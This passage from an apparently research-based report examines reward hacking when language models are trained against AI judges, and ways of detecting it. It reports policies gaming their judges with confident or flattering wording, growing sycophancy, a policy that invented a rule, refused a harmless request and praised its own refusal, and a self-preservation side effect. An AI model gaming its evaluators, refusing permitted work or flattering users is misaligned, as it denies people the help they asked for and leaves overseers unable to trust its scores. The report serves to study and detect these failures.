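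They also found that, on the policy's own answers, the judge's overall verdict correlated most closely with its verdict on dialectic (0.94), then logic (0.68), and least with rhetoric (0.53). This suggests that the reward depended on more than polish. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because one model gave all four verdicts together. If confident prose made an argument seem to settle the issue, it would have raised both the dialectic and overall verdicts.

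Self-judged training can teach something subtler than surface tricks. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model on its own verdicts about school mathematics problems, which have an answer key. To keep accuracy low, Zhou had the model answer without reasoning first. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. The newly accepted wrong answers were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic errors. When Zhou instead rewarded the model for matching the answer key, accuracy improved slightly and the judge's scores were not inflated.

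A coherent register can still be a surface feature. If an answer recommends the same action for the same reasons but uses "must" instead of "may", only its style has changed, even if fifty other stylistic features changed too. The researchers' argument shows that the policy did something more systematic than repeat a favourite phrase. It does not show whether the policy's moral judgment improved, which they tested on other questions.

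### Why a length penalty did not keep answers short

The average visible answer grew from 780 to 1,078 words over training, despite the length penalty. The penalty could not prevent this because it compares each answer only with others in its group. The table illustrates this with four invented answers, before and after adding 300 words to each.

| Answer | Length at first | Effect on reward | Length later | Effect on reward |
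|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | +0.40 | 900 | +0.40 |
| B | 700 | +0.13 | 1,000 | +0.13 |
| C | 800 | −0.13 | 1,100 | −0.13 |
| D | 900 | −0.40 | 1,200 | −0.40 |

The average length rises from 750 to 1,050 words, but answer A is still 150 words below it and answer D 150 words above, and the standard deviation is still 112 words. Adding the same number c to every length also adds c to the average, so c cancels in lengthᵢ − average length, and the standard deviation does not change. Every reward and advantage therefore stays the same. Doubling every length doesn't change them either, because the differences and the standard deviation both double.

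The penalty still favours the shorter answers in each group, but no more strongly at 1,000 words than at 100, so the reward doesn't reflect that the group as a whole has become long-winded. A fixed penalty per word would at least favour shorter answers more strongly as the differences in length grew. But if every answer gained exactly 300 words, subtracting the other answers' average reward would cancel the extra penalty.

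This explains why the penalty failed to stop the growth in length, but not what caused that growth. The judge favoured longer answers, with advantage rising by 0.30 standard deviations for each standard deviation of length. The penalty reduced that figure to −0.04, so shorter answers earned very slightly more reward. Shapira and colleagues' theorem would then predict almost no growth. But the theorem describes an ideal policy that can change the probability of each answer separately, whereas a real network that learns a new style changes many answers at once.

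De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that answers grew longer as a by-product of the style, because the rewarded words tended to appear in longer answers. Masking may have contributed by leaving the visible answer as the only part the reward could shape. They also mention the standard GRPO loss. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) explains that this loss divides by the length of each answer. A long, bad answer therefore spreads its negative advantage over more words, and training discourages each word less.

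A heavier length penalty would favour short answers more strongly, but it could also penalise good ones. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) notes that advantages within a group sum to zero, so a correct answer of above-average length can receive a negative advantage.

### More decisive, but no better at judging

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the policy on three public benchmarks. They used the first to check whether the model's choice changed when a dilemma's two options swapped places. This benchmark, from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), includes the 680 ambiguous dilemmas that An and Du drew on.

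The second was ELEPHANT, a benchmark built from requests for personal advice (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *Social Sycophancy*). Many come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A later version also gives the model the other side's account of the same conflict. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) gives the example of a 15-year-old who is angry that a parent went out for drinks without making dinner, paired with the parent's account of the evening. If a model clears both narrators of blame, it has sided with whoever was asking.

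ELEPHANT also measures whether a model accepts a questionable premise. One person who had nearly been hit by a car while longboarding asked how to become more fearless. A reply that only gives tips on fearlessness accepts the premise, while a better one might point out that some fear is useful.

The third benchmark, *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a model can pick the moral of each of 709 fables and short stories from five options. In one, a crane pulls a bone from a wolf's throat, and the wolf refuses to pay. The correct moral is to expect no reward for serving the wicked. The wrong options include morals from fables with similar characters and morals based on the opening lines alone, so a model that matches words or themes will often choose one of them.

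The table gives the results. Its last two columns are for the untrained model with four worked examples in its prompt, chosen either at random or to demonstrate the desired behaviour.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Random examples | Targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice changes with the order of options | 14.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Gives indirect, hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
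| Sides with the narrator in both versions | 45.3% | 44.0% | 48.8% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 81.4% | 29.0% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | – | – |

Training more than halved the order-dependent choices and made advice far more direct. The policy also recognised ambiguity slightly more often than before (19.1% against 16.0%), so these changes did not come from ignoring moral conflict. But it still sided with the narrator almost as often as before, accepted the user's framing more often, and did slightly worse on the fables.

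The framing result should be read cautiously because the model being tested also scored its own replies. Scoring by a separate 31-billion-parameter judge gave much higher acceptance rates, 54.3% before training and 58.6% after. Acceptance rose under both judges, but they seldom agreed on which replies showed it, so the increase is more reliable than the rates themselves.

The drop on fables is small, about 22 of 709 stories, but chance in the choice of stories does not explain it. The fable test is also the only one of these tests with clear right answers. But it measures how well a model understands a story as much as how well it makes moral decisions, and some of the morals are open to dispute. Marcuzzo and colleagues replaced a few that reflected outdated values.

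It is hard to say whether this was over-optimisation in the strict sense. The published benchmark results compare only the starting and final models, so they cannot show whether accuracy peaked partway through training. A tournament also scores each answer only against its rivals, so there is no simple curve of rising proxy reward to compare with the falling accuracy.

### Consistency and validity

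A judgment is consistent if irrelevant changes don't affect it. It is valid if it withstands a misleading premise and matches the right answer where there is one. Consistency under reordering is easy to measure without knowing the right answer, so it is an attractive gold reward for moral questions. By that measure alone, this training run was a clear success.

Giving the same verdict when the options swap places is not enough to show that a model judges well. A model that always sided with the narrator would be perfectly consistent, but its verdicts would be worthless because they would depend entirely on who was asking. On the ambiguous dilemmas, a fall in order effects may show only that the model now has a firmer preference, whatever the reason for it.

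There is still a good argument for caring about consistency. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) found inconsistency rates of up to 78% when models applied one moral theory to closely related versions of a scenario. It argues that nobody can treat such a model's output as a coherent ethical stance. Consistency is therefore necessary for good moral judgment, but not sufficient. A model can also be accurate without being equally consistent. *VALCON* (2026) reports a model that reached 94% accuracy on a test of values but scored only 71% when it had to recognise the values it had meant to express in its own writing.

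Consistency can also be specific to one kind of task. Scherrer and colleagues varied both the wording of their questions and the order of the options, whereas De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' measure covers only order. The trained policy's stability did not even extend to judging. When it judged the human-written arguments, the share of pairs where its verdict depended on order rose from 29.9% to 38.5%, although it agreed with people as often as before on the pairs where it gave the same verdict in both orders.

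The researchers tentatively suggest that the model is both firm and pliable because it is rewarded for reaching a verdict, which requires a premise, and the user's premise is the easiest to use. They have not tested whether the two tendencies grow together during training.

The worked examples fit this account. They made the untrained model more consistent than training did, but they also raised its acceptance of the user's framing far more. Targeted examples reduced how often the model sided with the narrator, but they also led it to call 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas irresolvable, up from 5. So the untrained model could already give stable, direct verdicts, and reinforcement learning may mainly have brought out that ability. Consistency and pliability can also occur together without training on a reward.

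### Changing the dilemmas and the masking

Two further runs each changed one part of the design. One replaced the dilemmas from novels with dilemmas a language model invented. The other removed the masking, so the reward also shaped the private reasoning.

Both runs matched the main run on consistency but sided with the narrator more often, by 4.6 and 3.7 percentage points. Training on the invented dilemmas produced most of the same style, almost as strongly, so the firm tone came from the reward and not from nineteenth-century prose.

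Removing the masking weakened the style to about 70% of its strength in the main run. Private reasoning grew by 47% and answers by only 17%, whereas in the main run the reasoning shrank from 392 to 265 words while the answers grew. The policy recovered 2.1 points on the fables but still scored below the untrained model. Despite its longer reasoning, it accepted the user's framing 5.8 points more often than the main run did.

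### When the judge is the policy

In all three runs the judge shared the policy's weights, so it changed as the policy trained. The researchers did not train a policy against a fixed judge, so they cannot tell whether the style comes from self-judgment or from rewarding argument quality in general. A model may also favour answers that resemble its own writing.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), small models wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge with a favourite animal scored the lists. The judge was usually the same base model as the policy. In 17 of the 46 valid set-ups, the policy's own preference shifted measurably towards the judge's animal, although the lists never mentioned it. The shifts were very small, and Kim and Choi detected none when the judge came from a different model family. On this evidence, some of a judge's quirks pass only to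 closely related policies.

The wrong answers in Zhou's mathematics experiment persuaded a wider range of judges. After training, judges from other companies' model families also accepted more of them, and three judges from different families unanimously accepted 55%. A different judge might therefore have prevented some of the hidden quirks in De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' policy, but it could easily have favoured confident arguments too.

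The experiment is also limited because the researchers trained only one small model, once per configuration, on English-language dilemmas and Western moral theories. Their statistical intervals account for variation between test questions but not between training runs, so repeating the main run might give a somewhat different result on the fables. However, all three runs showed the same broad pattern, so the whole finding is unlikely to be due to chance.

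The most important gap is that no person rated the trained policy's arguments, so the published results fit two explanations. If people would find the later arguments better, the judge measured argument quality well enough, and the mistake was to expect better moral judgment to follow. If people would find them only more forceful, the judge mismeasured the criterion from the start.

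## What happens to the values the criterion leaves out

In the gambling example, usefulness fell even with a perfect judge of compassion. Real training runs also damage values that the criterion leaves out, though not always for the same reason. Sometimes no answer could serve both the criterion and the omitted value, and sometimes such answers exist but training fails to find them.

### When a partial goal must backfire

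*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an AI agent whose goal includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about.

- The person gains from an increase in any attribute.
- Increasing any attribute uses up part of a limited resource.
- The goal rewards increases in the named attributes and ignores the rest.
- The agent continues until its score is as high as the resource allows.

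If this process settles down, every unnamed attribute ends at its lowest possible level. To see why, suppose an unnamed attribute were still above its minimum. The agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to increase a named attribute, which would improve the agent's score, so the process would not yet have settled.

The person may still come out ahead if the named attributes matter enough. A second theorem rules this out if, for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. If an unnamed attribute can also fall low enough, the person's utility eventually drops below any level, however low.

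As an example, suppose a language model's answer has honesty h and usefulness u, neither of which can be negative, and its total value is h + u. The model's effort is limited so that h² + u² cannot exceed 100, and each extra point of either quality takes more effort than the last. The proxy reward is honesty, which the judge measures perfectly.

| Honesty (proxy reward) | Usefulness | Total value |
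|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (start) | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 (peak) |
| 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

Total value rises and then falls, even though the judge never makes a mistake. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain this kind of turning point using sensitivity, the extra utility from an attribute divided by the extra resource it uses. At the start, a little more effort adds over three times as much value when it goes into honesty as when it goes into usefulness. The two sensitivities are equal at the peak. After that, the model loses more value in usefulness than it gains in honesty.

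The result also depends heavily on the example's assumptions. If the limit were h + u ≤ 10, each added point of honesty would reduce usefulness by one point, and the total would stay at 10. The loss is limited here because usefulness cannot fall below zero. It could be unlimited only if answers could do more and more harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss disappears if the agent keeps every attribute the goal leaves out at its starting level. Alternatively, the person can keep revising the goal to reward whichever attribute has the highest sensitivity at the time. In the example, that means rewarding honesty only until it reaches 7.1. This second method is guaranteed to work only if the agent takes small steps and wastes nothing, because a wasteful agent could severely reduce an attribute the goal leaves out for a tiny gain in one it rewards.

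For language models, the most doubtful assumption is that every attribute always uses up the resource. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) sets out a distinction from economics, in which two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes the other harder, and complements if it makes the other easier. Suppose honesty (h) and usefulness (u) are complements, and the limit is h² + u² − hu ≤ 100. A model that maximises honesty alone then ends with honesty at 11.5 and usefulness at 5.8. The highest total, 20, comes from 10 of each, so leaving out usefulness still lowers the total, but usefulness no longer collapses.

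Leaving values out may become a bigger problem as models use more tools. Wang and Huang assume that a model with T tools has at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, where α is the share of tool pairs that interact in ways that matter. If α is 0.5, the minimum is about 33 dimensions for 10 tools and 115 for 20. A criterion that names one value would then cover a smaller share of these dimensions as tools are added. Wang and Huang did not measure this growth rate.

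### Warmth and accuracy

The best-controlled evidence of a side effect comes from training for warmth. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

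The measure of warmth compared how probable a text was after a phrase such as "My friend said" and after "The stranger said". Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the models were tested at that point. Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

The tests had clear right answers. The warm models' error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The original models' error rates had ranged from 4% to 35%. The gap also changed with what the user said:

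| Question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No added context | 7.4 |
| User expresses admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User states a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| User states a wrong belief and expresses emotion | 12.1 |

The study's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average on plain questions.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.4 points to 7.0. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates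 rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, so fine-tuning itself was not the cause. Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

The researchers suggest that in human writing, warmth often goes with softened truths and a reluctance to contradict. A model that learns a warm tone may learn that reluctance too, even from examples that are factually accurate. Over-optimisation does not explain these models' errors, because the models learned by imitation. A lack of space or effort does not explain them well either, because length had little effect.

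The researchers consider the trade-off between warmth and accuracy genuine because it appeared across models and with both training and instructions. That is good evidence that the association is widespread, but not that it is unavoidable. A model can warmly tell someone that London is not the capital of France. Warmth and accuracy do not conflict on questions like this, and the loss of accuracy comes from what the models learned to associate with warmth.

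Training on other values also has side effects of this kind. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used direct preference optimisation to train eight models on each of 15 values, including privacy, humour and fairness. Training on any of these values made the models' language more human-like, and with it more validating and sycophantic.

A single criterion can override everything else that makes an answer good. In one study, researchers selected pairs of answers in which only one expressed the chosen value, and always marked that answer as the winner. For empathy, the original raters had preferred the other answer in 35,352 of 66,509 pairs, so the training went against their overall judgement slightly more often than it followed it. Training on positive values still made the models safer, so the losses did not extend to every value the criterion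 left out.

### Harmlessness and helpfulness

Anthropic's early preference models did worse than chance at picking the more helpful answer when trained only on harmlessness. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) examined this effect in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* by training 54 small preference models, each on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness, harmlessness, or both. The table gives average accuracy on four of their tests.

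| The preference model should favour | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal of an unsafe request | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| An answer to a safe request, over a refusal | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
| The better answer to an ordinary instruction | 15.9% | 95.6% | 94.2% |
| A correct answer over a superficially helpful one | 74.3% | 23.5% | 21.4% |

Training a policy against the harmlessness-only model would strongly encourage it to refuse safe requests, and could make it as evasive as the policy from the humanity-only run.

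The last row seems to support Tanwar and Atanasova's conclusion that training on harmlessness alone makes a preference model more robust to misleading answers. A simpler possible explanation is that the model marks down any answer that looks helpful. Such a model would choose wrongly when the helpful-looking answer is better and correctly when it is misleading, which would explain why the scores in the last two rows are close to mirror images. If so, the harmlessness-only model has not learned to detect errors, and its advantage would disappear on a test where good and bad answers looked equally helpful.

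Training on both objectives produced a compromise on the safe requests, but on the misleading answers the mixed model did no better than the helpfulness-only model. The researchers found that about half of the neurons most active for one objective were also among the most active for the other, compared with the 30% expected by chance. They then copied these shared neurons' activity from each single-objective model into the mixed one. On the harmlessness tests, activity from the two models usually moved accuracy in opposite directions, while the helpfulness tests showed little sign of conflict. These results come from small models, and a larger network might have more room to keep the objectives separate.

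The same tension appears in policies. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model by direct preference optimisation. They measured how often its answers were harmless and how often a judge found them more helpful than the starting model's.

| Training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
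|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| Both, one after the other | 97.5–99.8% | 34.4–46.4% |
| Both together | 99.4–99.6% | 53.0–54.4% |

Joint training made the model almost completely harmless and slightly more helpful than before. Sequential training therefore caused an avoidable drop in helpfulness. The gap between 54% and the 68% from helpfulness training alone is harder to interpret. Some of it may come from a real conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, since fully answering a request for dangerous instructions is harmful.

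Huang and colleagues attribute the rest of the problem to prompts that test only one value at a time. On prompts that tested only safety, over 30% of the model's answers got the lowest score for helpfulness, and sampling 64 answers per prompt instead of 16 did not raise the best available scores. A model cannot learn to be both safe and helpful from prompts that give it no opportunity to be both.

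In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters as agents on simulated tool-use tasks. Most of the requests were legitimate but risky. In one, the user asked to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without specifying the new dose. Before safety training, one model guessed a dose and changed the medical record. After safety training, it asked what the dose should be.

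Across all training methods, safer models were less helpful, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation. Training on both values together only produced another point on the line. In the training data, however, safety and helpfulness were almost uncorrelated, and some recorded attempts scored well on both. An agent could look up the relevant information, work out a safe course of action and then carry it out. The tasks therefore did not cause the trade-off. Plaut does not determine the cause, but notes that joint training had far fewer usable pairs.

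The order of training also mattered. About 84% of the gain in safety remained after later training on helpfulness, but almost none of the gain in helpfulness remained after later training on safety. Even under the same method, then, some values can be much more durable than others when the current criterion omits them.

### Helpfulness and compassion for animals

Training for helpfulness can also displace another value. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already learned compassion for animals from 3,000 synthetic texts. They trained copies of it further on either general helpfulness or coding, then scored the copies' answers to 30 English questions about the treatment of animals.

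| Further training | By imitation | By GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| Coding | 65.2% | 30.3% |
| Helpfulness | 35.7% | 15.4% |

In one question, a farmer wanted to control several hundred wild horses. The answer from the model trained to imitate helpfulness data recommended culling and fencing, with a budget, and scored zero. The answer from the model trained to imitate coding data described culling as perhaps the most effective option, but it also mentioned the difficulty of killing the horses humanely and suggested fertility control and rehoming. This second answer got full marks and was at least as practical as the first, so in this case compassion did not make the answer less helpful.

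The imitation results suggest that the content of the helpfulness data caused the damage, because coding data caused none. The researchers think helpfulness training uses the same parts of the network as moral judgement, while coding mostly uses other parts, but they did not examine the model's internals to check.

The GRPO results point more towards the method. Training on coding, which has nothing to do with animals, cut the score by 30 points, compared with 45 points for helpfulness training. Neither reward gave credit for compassion. Seawell and colleagues used a different preference model for each, which alone could account for the 15-point difference.

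Part of the loss may reflect a general decline in question-answering ability rather than a change in compassion. On the benchmark's control questions, the model trained to imitate helpfulness data scored 22%, against 56% for the starting model and 78% for the model trained on coding data. Known errors in the helpfulness dataset may have contributed to this decline. Training on a third kind of data, such as mathematics, would help to show whether helpfulness data is unusually harmful or coding data unusually safe.

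A wider claim in the study, that helpfulness training also harms moral reasoning in general, has weaker support. In one evaluation on 67 English scenarios, the helpfulness model scored 25.5 points below the coding model. In a separate multilingual evaluation that included 67 English scenarios from the same benchmark, the gap in English was 2.8 points.

### Values that rise together

Some values improve when training or selection targets another. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, had a model propose several continuations at each step of an answer and kept the one that a helpfulness reward scored highest. Helpfulness rose from 0.58 to 0.67, honesty from 0.30 to 0.41, and truthfulness from 0.19 to 0.28. Selecting for honesty also raised helpfulness.

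In the terms of the two-attribute example, these values look like complements. But reward models also supplied the final scores, and all three scores could have risen because the models tend to rate well-written answers higher. The pattern also did not hold when the researchers selected for accuracy in mathematics and tutoring, which made the answers less engaging.

The relations between human values predict some of these effects. People who want power also tend to want achievement and to care less about everyone's welfare. *Value Portrait* (2025) reports the same pattern in GPT-4o. Steering the model towards power raised its achievement score by 0.49 and lowered its score for universal concern by 1.10. The experiment did not train the model on a reward, so it shows only that the model had already learned how these values relate.

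### Side effects that depend on the method

If training on one value weakened others only because they conflict with it, the training method would hardly matter. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested this by raising 24 traits one at a time with several methods, including imitating examples and GRPO with a judge's score as the reward. Other traits typically shifted by about a quarter as much as the target trait.

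The side effects of imitation in one model correlated at 0.71 with those in other models, but at only 0.42 with the side effects of GRPO in the same model. Known relations between human traits predicted the effects of imitation only weakly, at 0.32. The warmth study used imitation, so it is an uncertain guide to what would happen if a developer rewarded warmth through a judge.

Some of the side effects are hard to explain as conflicts between values. Imitation training on virtue ethics raised spitefulness, though no plausible account of virtue requires spite. The same method raised self-preservation when models were trained on deontology, and made them more willing to carry out harmful requests when they were trained on cooperation. All three effects appeared in all three models, but Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so the exact sizes of the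 effects are uncertain.

Training on several values at once can also make a model worse. Shen and colleagues collected pairs in which helpfulness and honesty favoured different answers. Training a single model on the pooled pairs lowered helpfulness from 0.58 to 0.34 and honesty from 0.30 to 0.07. When they instead gave each value its own output layer and averaged the two layers' predictions, the scores were 0.61 and 0.35, both above the starting point. A real trade-off would have raised one score while lowering the other, so the fall in both suggests that the problem was how the labels were combined.

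## How proxy gaming is detected

The proxy reward rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting its judge, so developers need evidence from outside the reward to tell the difference. A second judge requires the most resources. Edited answers and questions with checkable answers require fewer, and developers can compute some statistics using only the text that training has already produced.

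### A second judge

The most direct method is to save the policy at regular intervals and have each saved version answer a fixed set of questions not used in training. The training judge and a stronger judge then score the same answers. The stronger judge should come from a different model family, because related models may share quirks. Yang and colleagues did this every 20 steps in their medical and science runs. Their stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, so they could afford it for periodic checks but not for training.

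The *proxy-gold gap* is the training judge's average score minus the gold judge's average score on the same answers. In the medical run it widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. One judge may be stricter than the other, so Yang and colleagues interpret only how the scores change, not the size of the gap.

If q is the true quality of the answers, b₁ the training judge's bias and b₂ the gold judge's bias, then

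gap = (q + b₁) − (q + b₂) = b₁ − b₂

Quality cancels out. If both biases are constant, the gap stays the same however much the policy improves. It widens when b₁ grows faster than b₂, as happens when the policy learns to write whatever the training judge overrates. These invented scores show four cases from the start of training to the end:

| Case | True quality | Training judge | Gold judge | Gap |
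|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each judge has a constant bias | 40 → 55 | 55 → 70 | 35 → 50 | 20 → 20 |
| The judges use different scales | 40 → 55 | 48 → 66 | 32 → 44 | 16 → 22 |
| The policy exploits only the training judge | 40 → 34 | 55 → 84 | 35 → 29 | 20 → 55 |
| The policy exploits a flaw that both judges share | 40 → 34 | 55 → 84 | 35 → 64 | 20 → 20 |

In the second case nothing is wrong, but the gap widens because the training judge adds 1.2 points for each point of quality and the gold judge adds only 0.8. The gold reward still rises, so a gold reward that falls while the proxy reward climbs is much better evidence of gaming than a widening gap alone. The last case is the dangerous one because true quality falls while the gap stays the same. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot rule out changes in the gold judge's errors as the policy changes.

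### Criteria that only the training judge accepts

When the judges use a rubric, developers can compare their verdicts on each criterion. Yang and colleagues define the *overclaim fraction* as the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the gold judge rejects. If all criteria have equal weight, the proxy-gold gap equals this fraction minus the share that only the gold judge marks as met. Late in the medical run, the overclaim fraction was 40.4% and the gap was 40.3 points, so nearly all the disagreement was on criteria that only the training judge marked as met. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic scoring in reinforcement learning, concludes that rubric judges in general err mostly by accepting too much.

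Every 25 steps, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures the share of newly credited criteria that all three models on its panel reject. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credits it now but did not at the previous checkpoint. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

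The share of new credit that comes from judge errors can rise without the policy exploiting the judge more. Once a policy has met most of the criteria it can genuinely meet, few real gains remain, so the share rises even if the judge errs no more often than before. This cannot explain the whole medical result, because the policy also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

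The study also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a compound criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer never stated, and in 29% the answer was on topic but missed the precise point. A judge could easily make the same mistakes with a moral rubric. If a criterion asks an answer to name the people affected and weigh their interests, a lenient judge might accept an answer that only names them. The mix of mistakes barely changed during training, so developers can use the errors at an early checkpoint as a good guide to what to look for later.

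### What a second judge can miss

A gold judge can miss proxy gaming if it shares the training judge's flaws. The policy that learned to invent a rule, refuse a harmless request and praise its own refusal fooled both judges, and *Checking the Checkers* describes this as hacking that has moved to the gold judge. Wang and colleagues report a similar pattern on public benchmarks. One of their policies, which had learned to praise its own answers, scored 23.7 on a strict test of instruction-following, against 33.3 for a policy trained without the planted bias. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers (10.5 against 8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that its new habits happened to suit that benchmark's evaluator.

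The choice of gold judge matters most where judges disagree. In *Checking the Checkers*, 18 judges had balanced accuracies from 56% to 85% on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* looked for values that the rubric omits by having a panel of three models compare answers from the trained policy and the starting model, with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it did not. The policy had been trained against the stronger judge, so misapplied criteria were not the main cause of this reversal.

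Separate scores for each quality suggested that the rubrics were the source of the problem. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for being correct or leaving something out.

A developer who trains on compassion could use this design by having the gold judge decide which answer is more compassionate and, separately, which is better overall. If the policy does worse on compassion, the training judge is probably mismeasuring it. If the policy does worse only overall, the criterion is probably too narrow. However, the overall verdict has its own biases, and a judge that penalises long answers could also produce the second result.

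### Editing the answers

Developers without a better judge can still test the one they have by changing an answer's wording while keeping the advice, then changing the advice while keeping the wording. A valid judge's score should move clearly only when the advice changes. The scores below are invented, and the answer is the plain-spoken one from the gambling example.

| Version of answer B | Judge's compassion score |
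|---|---|
| Original: advises against the loan and suggests seeing a debt adviser together | 5.0 |
| Same advice, with "your feelings are valid" and "you are a caring sister" added | 7.5 |
| Same plain style, but advises cutting off all contact with the brother | 4.4 |

The comforting phrases change the score by 2.5 points, while much harsher advice changes it by only 0.6. A policy trained against this judge would raise its score far more by adding such phrases than by improving its advice.

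To find out whether a policy has learned to exploit the training judge through wording, developers can have another model rewrite the policy's answers in plain prose at each checkpoint, keeping the advice and the reasons. The judge then scores both versions. If the original answers have gained 16 points since training began and the plain versions only 4, wording accounts for most of the gain.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) use tests of this general kind in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. Wang and colleagues note that this work covers models trained by direct preference optimisation and systems other than language models. Its results may therefore not apply to reinforcement learning against a prompted moral judge.

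The method depends on edits that change an answer's wording but not its content. A rewrite can drop a reason or make a vague suggestion more definite, so people need to check a sample. Wording and content are harder to separate in moral language because they overlap. "You must tell her" states a stronger duty than "you may want to tell her", and a few kind words to someone in distress can be part of a compassionate answer. Developers have to decide before the test which changes count as wording, or they may explain away any result they dislike.

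### Planting a known bias

Detectors are hard to evaluate on real training runs because nobody knows when the gaming began. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately biasing the score with a bonus for particular words, blessings, self-praise or a fixed layout. They recorded the score with and without the bonus, so they could track the gaming directly.

They dated its onset using the average difference between the biased and clean scores and the share of high-scoring answers that contained the rewarded feature, both smoothed over time. Onset was the first step at which both signals had reached set thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds, used the most common onset step, and gave the earliest and latest as a range. The range was steps 478 to 492 for self-praise on instruction-following tasks and steps 301 to 443 for the layout,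 which spread slowly.

The researchers then gave several detectors only what a developer would normally have: the step number, prompt, answer, rubric and overall score. Their own detector is a language-model agent that compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, counts how often the suspected feature appears, and searches for the step at which it became much more common.

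| Detector | Runs missed, out of 6 | Average error in dating the onset |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built agent, better version | 0 | 20 steps |
| Purpose-built agent, other version | 0 | 28 steps |
| General coding agents, four models | 0 | 33 to 70 steps |
| Monitor that examines each step in isolation | 3 | 72 steps in the runs it caught |
| The same monitor, also given the scores | 3 | 100 steps in the runs it caught |

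The monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the gaming in all three medical runs. A blessing at the end of a medical answer looks harmless unless the reader knows that such blessings used to be rare. General coding agents compared steps but sometimes relied on the wrong clue. One dated the start of self-praise in a medical run about 300 steps too early.

These error rates are probably lower than they would be in moral training, because each run had one simple planted feature, whereas a real judge has several biases that are hard to separate. All six runs contained gaming, so the comparison cannot measure how often the detectors would raise a false alarm on a run without gaming.

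### Choices and known answers

A program can score some tests of moral behaviour without a judge. It can check whether the policy picks an expected action, changes its choice when the options swap places, sides with whichever person tells the story, or gives the right answer where there is one. Each test is easy to pass for the wrong reason, as the table shows.

| Test | A policy that could pass without good judgement |
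|---|---|
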